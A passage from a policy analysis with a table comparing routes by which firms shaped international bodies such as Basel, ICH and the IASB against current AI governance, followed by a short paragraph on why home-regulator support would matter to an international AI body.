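| 5. Support from the home regulator | Basel needed its members' agreement | The United States opposes global governance of AI | Washington has also acted against a developer |
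| 6. Staffing delegations | Governments chose company employees | Microsoft staff led European delegations | The Commission checks the finished standards |
| 7. Strict rules that burden rivals | Small firms found fixed costs harder to bear | Anthropic wants audits and speed limits | Its proposal exempts small developers |
| 8. A founding seat | Regulators invited companies to co-found ICH | Developers founded their own forum | The forum has no government members |
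| 9. An adopter's threat to leave | The IASB depended on the EU | None so far | There is no comparable body to leave |

Support from the home regulator would probably rank higher among these routes if governments created an international AI body that needed every member's agreement. The Basel evidence for this route is fairly strong, and the United States would almost certainly be the member that the others most needed to keep.
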